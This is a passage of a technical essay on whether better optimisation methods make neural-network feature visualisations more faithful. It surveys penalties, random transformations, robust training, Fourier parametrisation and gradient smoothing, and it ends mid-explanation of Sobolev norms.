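# Do better optimisation methods make feature visualisations more faithful to a neural network?

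## How feature visualisation works and what would count as a better image

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what some part of an artificial neural network responds to, by constructing an input that makes that part respond strongly and looking at it. Researchers mostly apply it to networks that take in images, because the constructed input is then a picture. Such a network passes the pixels through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from the numbers in the layer before. A unit is whichever part of the network one wants to study, such as a single activation or the final score for "school bus". If a picture full of fur gives a unit a very high value, the natural guess is that the unit detects fur.

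Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace feature visualisation to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain angle. Hubel and Wiesel had to guess which images to try. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can instead calculate how a small change to each pixel would change a neuron's activation, and use the results to build an image.

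The image that feature visualisation produces depends on the search method. Papers since 2009 have proposed many improvements to the search, and the images have become far easier to recognise, but they do not necessarily show more about the network. To judge whether they do, we need to know what each improvement changes and what would make an image faithful to the unit.

### One run of the search

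Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the search as an optimisation problem. The obvious way to characterise a unit is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the unit most, but then somebody has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common. Erhan and colleagues saw no need to stay inside the dataset. They looked for

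x* = argmax s(x), over images with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is an image written as a list of pixel values, s(x) is the unit's activation while the network's weights stay fixed, and x* is the image at which s is highest. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values, since otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. Later papers mostly write x* = argmax s(x) and control the pixel values in other ways. Erhan and colleagues named the technique activation maximisation, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) credits them with it.

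A run begins with noise: Erhan and colleagues drew every pixel at random between 0 and 1. The network processes this image, and one reads off s(x). Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, then gives the gradient ∂s/∂x, which has one number per pixel and tells how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. (In training, the weights change and the images stay put; here it is the other way round.) The image takes a small step in the direction of the gradient,

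x ← x + η ∂s/∂x

with η the step size, and the cycle repeats. After each step Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average norm of their dataset, and they stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Their images were tiny, 28×28 or 12×12 pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, run essentially the same loop for 1,000 steps on current image classifiers.

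For a unit in the first layer the search is hardly needed. The unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, s(x) = w·x + b, and the best image of fixed norm is the list of weights itself, rescaled: x* = ρw/‖w‖. Anyone who has that picture knows how the unit ranks every possible input. One layer further up this is no longer so. The activation becomes

s(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + …

where σ is a squashing function that goes flat at both ends, and the gradient becomes

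v₁σ′(w₁·x)w₁ + v₂σ′(w₂·x)w₂ + …

When a first-layer unit sits on a flat part of σ, its slope σ′ is close to zero and its weights add almost nothing to the sum. The uphill direction therefore depends on the current image. Two runs from different starting points can climb towards different mixtures of first-layer patterns and stop at different local maxima, which are images that no small change improves, although a better image may exist elsewhere. A deep network stacks many such layers. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, each of which can produce its own local maximum. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

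Erhan and colleagues ran the optimisation from nine random starts per unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar peak activations, on handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of natural images. On 20×20 patches, the patterns were no longer consistent. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often lead to similar images in larger networks too. However, I would not take these results as proof that a unit's activation has a single peak.

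Images of random noise resemble one another, so the runs may all start close together. Researchers have had some success reaching other peaks by starting from averages of similar training images.

### What the search can aim at

The target s is a choice too. Olah and colleagues list a neuron at one position in the image, a channel (the activations that one filter produces at all positions), a whole layer, and a class score. They used channels for most of their pictures. For class scores there are two versions. The network first computes a raw score z for each class, the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

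pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An optimiser can raise the probability of a class by lowering the logits of the other classes, without adding evidence for the class itself. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a logit of 1 for "bee" and 0 for everything else gives "bee" a probability of about 0.3%. Lowering the other 999 logits to −10 raises that to about 98%, with no more evidence of a bee than before. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising logits instead of probabilities. They were not sure that suppression of the other classes explained the difference, and suggested that the softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

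There is still an argument for using the softmax. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, perhaps more strongly, and so may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, met the same problem in a model that predicts human brain activity from video. Maximising the predicted activity of one brain area tended to raise that of many areas together, so they maximised the area's predicted activity minus the average over the rest of the cortex.

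The target can be a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single component of the network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) looks for images whose activations align with a direction that represents a concept such as "boat". *SALVE* (2025) targets sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by a second network as it learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active components. Two images with different targets are not competing answers to the same question.

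### Five ways to change the method

Maximising the activation alone usually yields something close to noise, and most papers on the subject offer a remedy. Nearly all the remedies fit one scheme. Let z be the numbers that the search adjusts and g the rule that turns them into an image. The search then maximises

s(g(z)) − λR(g(z)), with g(z) in an allowed set C

where R is a penalty and λ its weight. A method can differ from its predecessor in any of these places, and papers tend to call all of it "better optimisation".

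| Part | What it is | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The rule that produces the next candidate: gradient ascent, Adam (which adapts the step size for each coordinate), an evolutionary search | The route only |
| Parametrisation | The coordinates z: pixels, or Fourier coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of waves | The route only, if z can express every image |
| Regulariser | A penalty R, or random shifts and rotations that the image must withstand | The objective |
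| Constraint | A limit C that no candidate may cross, such as a fixed norm | The allowed images |
| Learned prior | A separately trained model of realistic images | The objective or the allowed images |

Some methods change the coordinates and constrain the image at the same time. Bladon and Bent store their image as Fourier coefficients, but they keep only a 64×64 grid of them for a 256×256 image, which rules out fine detail. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) also uses Fourier coefficients, and fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs, so the search can only shift the waves. Blurring the image at every step acts as a penalty on fine detail, whereas blurring the gradient is a form of preconditioning, which changes the direction and speed of the search but not the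 objective.

A learned prior can be added in two ways. Nguyen and colleagues describe searching through the input codes of an image generator, which limits the results to pictures the generator can produce. The other way is to add a term to the objective for how probable an image is under a trained model, so that unrealistic images remain possible but score worse. Both methods add information to the picture from outside the network being visualised.

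A method that changes only the optimiser's route can still change the final image. If the function being maximised has a single peak, every competent optimiser will eventually reach the same image, but if it has many, different routes can lead to different images. Two such methods can still be compared because both try to maximise the same function over the same images, so the one that reaches the higher value has searched better. This comparison no longer works if the methods use different penalties or allow different sets of images. A lower activation, for example, may be the intended effect of a penalty.

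### Four tests of faithfulness

Erhan and colleagues compared three ways of visualising the same units and conceded that they had no objective measure for ranking them. Later papers have such measures but use "faithful" in different senses. Fel and colleagues use the word for methods that depend only on the network under study, with no outside image model. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for images that activate the feature strongly. An image can meet both standards and still mislead, so it helps to name the test each time.

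The activation test measures how strongly the image activates the unit, compared with noise or natural images. It is the easiest test to pass because the search maximises activation. Bladon and Bent's best colour image for the brain's face area reached a predicted activation of 0.343, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph.

The processing test checks whether a visualisation activates the earlier units that its target unit normally draws on, as a good one should. A unit for cats, for example, might draw on units for paws or ears. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) score the similarity of activations at each layer. A score of 1 means that the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. The researchers consider a good result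 necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation.

The prediction test relies on human judgement. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a unit and then two new photographs, and asked which photograph activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This test comes closest to measuring what people ordinarily mean by understanding a unit, but the result also depends on the viewer and on how hard the pairs are.

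The recovery test requires a feature that is known independently of the visualisation. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted 12 such features in a classifier by altering its training data. One of them makes the network label images with a smiley-face patch as bullfrogs, so a visualisation of the bullfrog score should contain something like a smiley. The implanted patches and styles changed the network's answer in 82% to 100% of cases, but the everyday objects, such as forks, did so in only 31% to 43%, so missing a fork is weaker evidence against a visualisation method than missing a smiley.

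An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. The activation test concerns the value of s at one point, while the prediction test concerns its values at other points, which can't always be inferred from the peak. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut. The donut image activates the unit strongly but would mislead anyone about its response to photographs. Conversely, natural photographs usually activate units less than optimised images do, yet they helped Borowski and colleagues' participants more. The network processes a photograph as a natural input by definition, but the photograph can still be a poor guide. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from that picture alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible.

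A failed recovery test can be hard to interpret. When Bladon and Bent optimised an image for the brain area that responds to places, the image activated that area more than any of the other six areas they examined, but it showed parallel lines and no recognisable scene. The search may have missed what the model had learned, or the model may never have learned that the area responds to scenes, in which case the lines accurately reflect a poor model. Implanted features largely avoid this ambiguity because researchers can check directly that the network responds to them.

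Plausibility is how closely a visualisation resembles natural images, and it is not one of the four tests. A photorealistic shark would look equally plausible as a picture of any network's shark unit, including one that recognises sharks by the blue water around them. In practice plausibility overlaps a little with the processing test, because Fel and colleagues' plausibility score measures the distance to real photographs of the class inside the network's intermediate layers. But they say that realistic images need not explain a network well. They add that a visualisation may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to expose a spurious feature, and it would then score worse on their measures.

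## High-frequency patterns, and what penalties and random transformations do to them

Plain gradient ascent on an image classifier usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues start from a random image and raise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of the 2012 network AlexNet. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognise anything in it. The image consists of high-frequency patterns, in which colour and brightness alternate every few pixels. Broad shapes and gradual shading are low frequencies. *Feature Visualization* reports that a well-chosen step size does not prevent this noise. A long run brings out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates.

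Removing the noise makes the image more faithful if the noise is an artefact of the optimisation. But if the network responds to such patterns in ordinary use, a clean image leaves out part of what the unit does.

### How the layers put a grid into the gradient

Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, sometimes by using convolutions with stride 2. In these, the layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across the image two pixels at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16×16 image and a 2×2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At stride 2 the kernel's positions do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights. The gradient of the sum of all the outputs with respect to a pixel is that weight, which is 1 for three pixels in every 2×2 block and −1 for the fourth. Gradient ascent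 on this sum therefore brightens three pixels and darkens the fourth, adding a regular grid of dots whatever the starting image. At stride 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its gradient would be their sum, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so no grid would appear.

The effect can be more extreme when a layer skips positions entirely. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that the widely used classifiers ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain 1×1 convolutions with stride 2. Such a layer reads only one position in four, so the other three receive no gradient through it. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains the grids more generally. The gradient passes backwards through a strided convolution as a transposed convolution, which many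 networks also use to enlarge images. This operation leaves checkerboards in the gradient, as it does in the enlarged images.

Pooling layers add to the problem. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so all the gradient for that window goes to one value. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured how much of a ResNet-50's gradient lies at each frequency and found a jump in the high frequencies at each max-pooling step. Average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window, reduced them. The paper concludes that max-pooling is a primary source of the noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had called strides and pooling an important part of the cause, but said that the rest was not fully understood.

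The gradient that produces these patterns is correct. In the 2×2 example, the sum of the outputs does grow fastest if the fourth pixel gets darker. The grid is a property of the function that the network computes, so a better optimiser would only produce it faster.

### Patterns that classifiers use and people do not notice

The noise is also closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a small alteration. Making such an image uses the same gradient ascent, but starts from a photograph instead of random noise.

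Researchers disagree about why networks respond to such alterations. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, describes two explanations from the research literature. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the alterations carry useful information. They trained a new network only on adversarial examples, labelled with the classifier's wrong answers. For example, a bird altered so that the classifier took it for a bicycle was labelled "bicycle". The new network did well on ordinary photographs. Since the visible content of its training images did not match the labels, it must have learned from the alterations, and these must have something to do with real bicycles.

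Gilmer and colleagues studied a much simpler problem, in which a network had to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes had the wrong length. A network can therefore be right on nearly all its data and still respond wrongly in directions that the data hardly test.

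Both explanations attribute the noise to the network, but they have different consequences for feature visualisation. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a smooth picture of a unit leaves out evidence that the unit uses on photographs. If the noise comes from directions in which the data hardly test the network, it reveals a weakness of the network but little about how the network handles photographs, so leaving it out does less harm. Both explanations could easily be true, but of different patterns in the same image.

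### Networks for which plain ascent works

One can test whether the optimiser or the network is to blame by keeping the search and changing the network. Adversarial training makes this possible. Ordinary training chooses weights θ that minimise the average loss L, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst small change δ to each image:

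min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. A network with low loss under this rule is called robust, and it can't depend much on patterns that a change of size ε could add or erase. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that, as a side effect, the gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible features of the image, while those of standard networks looked like noise.

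In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied this to feature visualisation. They trained two ResNet-50 networks, one normally and one adversarially, on photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs and birds. They maximised single activations in the last layer before the output, with no penalty and no random transformations. On the standard network, optimisation easily reached high activations, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. On the robust network, it produced recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs. Each unit yielded the same concept from different starting images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Results on the full ImageNet collection were nearly identical.

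Ascent therefore worked on both networks, and the difference came from their weights. Strides and pooling cannot fully explain it either, because both networks have the same architecture. Training can evidently produce weights that give a legible gradient despite the grid.

In a companion paper, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised class scores and got fairly realistic pictures. It helped that the search started from random images with the average colours, layout and pixel correlations of photographs of the class, and had to stay within a fixed distance of the start. The pictures beat those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards images that another classifier labels with confidence. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where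 lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Santurkar and colleagues explain the gap by saying that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which often produce confident answers in other networks too. This is a good reason to distrust any measure of plausibility that relies on a classifier's confidence.

Their robust ImageNet network was also only 45% accurate. However, *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found interpretable gradients in networks that were trained against very small changes and were about as accurate as standard ones. According to *MAGIC* (2022), the gradients become more structured as ε grows. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) repeated the visualisation of single units with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because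 it looks for the worst change in one step instead of seven. The features were slightly less complex but still far clearer than the noise from standard training.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many copies of the image with random noise added. The link also holds in the other direction. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and the classifiers became more robust.

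When *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* appeared in 2023, nobody had settled why robust classifiers produce legible pictures. The paper proposes that the reason is robustness to changes that lead away from the set of natural images. It also reports that robust gradients resemble the directions in which image-generating diffusion models push a noisy image to make it more realistic. If so, a robust classifier contains something like a model of natural images, and the legible pictures partly reflect that.

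People seem to respond to some of the same features as robust networks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs to change a robust network's answer. The alterations were up to 30 in size, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. They also changed human viewers' answers, but random alterations of the same size did not.

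A clear picture from a robust network can't be used to explain a standard one, which has different weights and may respond to other things. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way of building a human prior into the network, since the researcher picks changes that people ignore and trains the network to ignore them too. A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suspects that such training only treats symptoms, by making the network rely less on certain features. But the method has an advantage for explaining the robust network itself, because only the network and the starting image shape the picture during the search. The pictures can also reveal the network's flaws. When Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier of horses and zebras to turn one animal into the other, one version altered the background instead of the animal, which suggests that the classifier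 had learned to rely on the background.

### Penalties on fine detail

For a standard network, the usual remedy is a penalty R, with weight λ, on noisy images:

argmax s(x) − λR(x)

Each step then follows ∂s/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x instead of the gradient of s alone.

Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi brought into this field in 2015, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 7. A single sharp edge, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, has a total variation of 1, and so does a gradual rise from 0 to 1 over the whole row. The penalty therefore discourages repeated ups and downs but does not penalise a sharp edge more than a gradual rise. Squaring the differences first would still give the edge a penalty of 1 but the gradual rise only 1/7, so the search would tend to blur edges.

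Blurring works without an explicit R. The search replaces the image with a slightly blurred copy and then adds the gradient step:

x ← blur(x) + η ∂s/∂x

Suppose the blur gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's value along the row. It completely removes a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1, multiplies a wave four pixels long by 0.5, and multiplies a wave sixteen pixels long by 0.96. If the gradient adds the same amount to all three at every step, their strengths level off at 1, 2 and about 26 times that amount. Fine detail therefore needs a much stronger gradient to survive. A drawback is that the blur also rounds off sharp edges, because they consist partly of fine waves.

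A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, so it smooths flat areas but preserves strong edges. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a slight improvement on blurring. The filter should therefore do little to remove a high-contrast checkerboard, because the nearest pixels of similar colour are part of the pattern. It has to be applied before the noise grows strong.

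All these penalties lower the score of images with fine detail, even when the unit detects that detail. Take a unit that computes w·x with w = (1, −1, 1, −1) on a row of four pixels, each between −1 and 1. The image that activates it most is the stripe pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), with an activation of 4. The stripes have a total variation of 6, so their penalised score is 4 − 6λ. An image with a single edge, (1, −1, −1, −1), has an activation and a total variation of 2, so it scores 2 − 2λ. The stripes score highest for λ below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 no image scores higher than the single edge, and above 1 uniform grey is best. Someone who sets λ to 0.6 therefore gets a clean picture of an edge from a unit that detects stripes. They couldn't tell this from the picture or from its activation, which is well above that of a blank image.

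### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

Instead of naming a kind of image to avoid, one can demand that the image still activate the unit after small random changes. The objective becomes an average over transformations T:

argmax E_T[ s(T(x)) ]

In practice, each step applies one random transformation to the image and follows the gradient of the result, so the averaging happens over many steps. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced random shifts, or jitter, in 2015. Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps, each of which shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, changes its scale by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

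Such an average cancels the stripe unit's filter but only weakens a smoother one. Shifting the image by one pixel has the same effect as shifting the filter one pixel the other way. If the row wraps around at its ends, the stripe unit's filter (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1), and the average of the two is (0, 0, 0, 0). A smoother filter, (1, 1, −1, −1), becomes (1, −1, −1, 1), and the average is (1, 0, −1, 0). This average has the same broad shape as the original filter, and its highest possible response to an image of fixed norm is 71% of the original's.

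Jitter is well suited to removing the grids that strided convolutions produce. In the 2×2 example, averaging the gradient over the four possible shifts gives every pixel (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the dots disappear and only a uniform brightening remains.

The stripe unit does respond to stripes, but under the averaged objective every image scores zero, so the gradient vanishes and the search stays where it started. Jitter does no harm if the unit responds to stripes wherever they fall. With an activation of |w·x|, for example, both positions of the stripes give 4. Rotation and rescaling still do harm, because they require values for points between the original pixels, which the program computes by averaging neighbours. Halfway between 1 and −1 the average is 0, so a texture one pixel wide fades whatever the unit responds to.

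Randomised smoothing has the same mathematical form as jitter, with added noise as the random change. But a smoothed classifier also averages over noise when it classifies photographs, so the averaged objective describes the system that people use. With jitter, the averaging happens only during the search, not when the network is used normally.

### Comparing the remedies by eye

By the mid-2010s, researchers had several remedies to compare. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) placed images from earlier papers beside their own for the same classes of CaffeNet or similar networks. They used the classes shown in the earlier papers to avoid picking ones that suited their own method.

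| Remedy | What they saw |
|---|---|
| Penalty on extreme pixel values | Fewer extreme colours, but unnatural colours overall |
| Blur at every step | Recognisable objects with blurred edges |
| Matching small patches of real photographs | Repeated fragments and little detail |
| Total variation | Better than the three remedies above |
| Total variation with jitter | No better than total variation alone |
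| Jitter with a blur that weakens during the run | As good as total variation with jitter |

Several quite different remedies work about equally well, which suggests that having some smoothing matters more than its exact form. None of them stopped the search from filling the image with repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this repetition in 2016 by first making one blurry object under heavy smoothing and then sharpening mostly the centre. They also started runs from the average of 15 similar photographs, which gave more natural colours and settings. For example, a blurry brown area in an average of milk-can photographs turned into a table under the can. The table makes the picture more plausible, but because the brown area came from the photographs, the table is weaker evidence that the milk-can unit responds to tables.

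These images also show that a more natural-looking image can have a lower activation. The network scored some of the pictures for "grocery store" higher as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". The researchers note that the target class would surely have scored highest without regularisation.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compare seven methods on CaffeNet: four that act on pixel values, smoothness or small patches; the two additions from 2016; and a search through an image generator, which they prefer. They observe that the simpler penalties correct only local statistics. An image for "bell pepper" may have the right shiny green skin in several places and no whole pepper. Perhaps the network learned only the skin. But a search that changes single pixels can also add another patch of skin more easily than it can rearrange the picture into one pepper, and we can't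 tell from the images which explanation is right.

Both comparisons share some authors, concern class outputs of the same old architecture, and rest on what their authors call a subjective judgement. They compare how recognisable the images are, which is at best a measure of plausibility. A remedy that works well in one setting can also fall short in another. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) visualised units in networks that steer simulated robot arms. Blur with random scaling and jitter worked best of the remedies they tried, but it did not completely remove the patterns from strided convolutions. They used only 20 steps per image, which may have been too few for the random shifts to average out.

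### Tuning until the image looks right

Researchers choose the settings for all of these methods by looking at the images. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the network's state in terms of natural images before anyone interprets it. He recommends showing many images instead of one.

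An undated essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems develops the objection further. While the search adjusts pixels to raise an activation, researchers adjust the search itself, keeping changes that make the images easier to understand. The essay compares this with a psychologist who tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. Legible images from such a process are poor evidence that a network's units have meanings people can grasp, because the process selects for legibility. The essay adds that nobody has conclusively shown that natural photographs lack the high-frequency patterns the tuning removes.

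Part of the reply is also in the essay, which notes that exploratory work is a normal first step when nobody has a clear hypothesis, and does no harm as long as people treat the images as suggestions to test. Engstrom and colleagues did a modest test of this kind when they compared their images with the test photographs that produced the strongest activations.

The effect of tuning is also limited. *Feature Visualization* used one recipe for most of its images, and a difference between two units under the same recipe must come from the network or from chance in the search. The recipe also doesn't make every unit look meaningful. Engstrom and colleagues point out that in the last layer before GoogLeNet's output, it gives attractive pictures with no consistent meaning. They also tried jitter and rotation on another standard network, VGG16, and the images were still much harder to recognise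 than those from their robust network without regularisation. So the objection counts most against general claims that networks are intelligible, and less against a comparison of two units in one network.

The choice of settings is more likely to distort comparisons between networks. According to the 2019 survey, different architectures, especially those of different depths, often need different settings to give their best images. If one network's units look like objects and another's like textures, the settings may be the cause.

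## How the update rule and the image's coordinates change the result

Penalties and random transformations change what the search maximises, while other methods keep the same objective and change how the search moves through the space of images. *Feature Visualization* describes its work on these methods as probably its biggest technical contribution. Such methods can still produce a different picture if the search stops early or the objective has several peaks.

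### Which direction is steepest

Gradient ascent changes the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest, and that direction depends on how we measure the size of a step. A small change d to the image x raises the activation s by about g·d, where g is the gradient ∂s/∂x. Steepest ascent picks the d that gives the largest rise among all changes of the same size.

If size means ordinary length, the L2 norm, the best d is proportional to g. If it means the largest change to any one pixel, the L∞ norm, every pixel should change by the full amount allowed, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A more general measure is

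size² = dᵀMd

where M is a positive definite matrix that makes some changes count as larger than others. The best d is then proportional to M⁻¹g.

Suppose an image has two pixels and its gradient is g = (4, −2). This is the sum of a coarse part (1, 1), which brightens both pixels, and a fine part (3, −3), which increases the contrast between them. The L2 step has the direction (4, −2), with three times as much fine change as coarse. The L∞ step has the direction (1, −1), which changes only the contrast. If M makes the length of a contrast change ten times its ordinary length, M⁻¹ multiplies the fine part by 0.01. The step is then (1, 1) + (0.03, −0.03) = (1.03, 0.97), which brightens both pixels almost equally. A small step in any of the three directions raises the activation.

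*Feature Visualization* compares three valid search directions for the same objective and shows that they look radically different. The L∞ direction contains more high-frequency detail than the L2 gradient, and the direction in a "decorrelated" space contains less.

### Changing the coordinates changes the distance

In practice nobody writes down M. It is easier to store the image in other coordinates z, with x = Wz, and run ordinary gradient ascent on z. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to z is Wᵀg. A step of ηWᵀg in z therefore moves the image by

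ηWWᵀg

so WWᵀ plays the part of M⁻¹. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) makes the same point in general terms: multiplying the gradient by a preconditioner is equivalent to optimising in another parametrisation. If W is invertible, Wᵀg is zero only where g is zero, so the peaks stay where they were. After the same number of steps, however, the two searches have usually reached different images.

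*Feature Visualization* suggests choosing W so that the coordinates of natural images are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels in photographs, this requires WWᵀ = Σ, and the step becomes ηΣg. A gradient on one pixel then also changes the pixels that usually vary with it in photographs. For two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.98, the variance of their sum is 99 times the variance of their difference, which is close to the factor of 100 in the example above. The search therefore depends on the statistics of natural images, even though the objective has no term for them.

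For a whole image, Σ is a huge matrix, but the Fourier transform simplifies it. Neighbouring pixels are about equally correlated everywhere in a photograph, which makes the Fourier coefficients roughly uncorrelated. Whitening then only requires a scale factor for each wave. In photographs the power of a wave falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency, so its amplitude falls as 1/f. The parametrisation therefore divides each coefficient by f. Lucent, a PyTorch version of the software released with the 2017 article, has a setting for the exponent of f, which defaults to 1.

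Plain gradient ascent applies the division by f twice, once through Wᵀ and once through W. In an image 224 pixels wide, f ranges from 1 to 112 cycles per image width, so for the same gradient the finest wave grows 112² = 12,544 times more slowly than the coarsest.

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colours. Olah and colleagues measured how the colour channels vary together in the training images and applied a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a covariance matrix as LLᵀ with L lower triangular. Suppose red and green both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then L has the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44). A gradient of (1, 0) means that more red would raise the activation and green makes no difference. It changes the pixel by LLᵀ(1, 0) = (1, 0.9), which makes it lighter and yellower instead of pure red. In natural images, the colour channels mostly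 vary together, so garish colours grow slowly.

Lucent then passes the result through a sigmoid function, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. This also changes the speed of the search, because the sigmoid is flat near its ends. For the same gradient, a pixel's value changes about 640 times more slowly at 0.99 than at 0.5.

### Smoothing the gradient instead of the image

Blurring the gradient is an older way of doing much the same. Over a long run, it has a different effect from blurring the image. As an example, we can use the blur and the three waves from the previous section, with a gradient that adds 1 to the strength of each wave at every step. The table gives their strengths after 100 steps.

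| Wavelength | Image blurred at every step | Gradient blurred at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 1 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 2 | 50 |
| 16 pixels | 26 | 96 |

When the search blurs the image, what it added in the first step is filtered a hundred times, whereas blurring the gradient filters each contribution only once. The four-pixel wave is therefore held to 2 with image blurring but reaches 50 with gradient blurring. For this reason, *Feature Visualization* hesitates to call gradient blurring a regulariser, since it resists high frequencies but still lets them form if they keep appearing in the gradient. The zero in the table is an exception because this particular blur removes the two-pixel wave completely, which makes it a constraint that no number of steps can overcome. A Gaussian blur makes fine waves grow extremely slowly without quite excluding them.

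Laplacian-pyramid normalisation adjusts how fast each scale of detail changes during the run. It splits the gradient into bands, one for each scale, divides each band by its own strength, and adds the bands back together. If the fine band is 20 times as strong as the coarse one, both contribute equally afterwards. Olah and colleagues describe the method as a kind of adaptive learning rate in the space that gradient blurring uses. A drawback is that it also amplifies a band in which the gradient has almost vanished, so the search may not settle near a peak.

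Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, put these methods into one formula:

x ← Kₑ ∗ (x + η K_f ∗ g)

Here ∗ means filtering, K_f smooths the gradient and Kₑ smooths the updated image. The schemes take their names from "demons" methods for aligning medical images. The fluid scheme smooths only the gradient, the elastic scheme smooths only the image, and the fluid-elastic scheme smooths both. The paper shows that the elastic scheme with a Gaussian filter is equivalent to penalising the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The elastic schemes therefore change the objective, while the fluid scheme changes only the distance.

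Their own proposal is a different filter. The L2 norm treats a smooth change and a noisy one of the same length alike. A Sobolev norm also counts how much the change varies from pixel to pixel:

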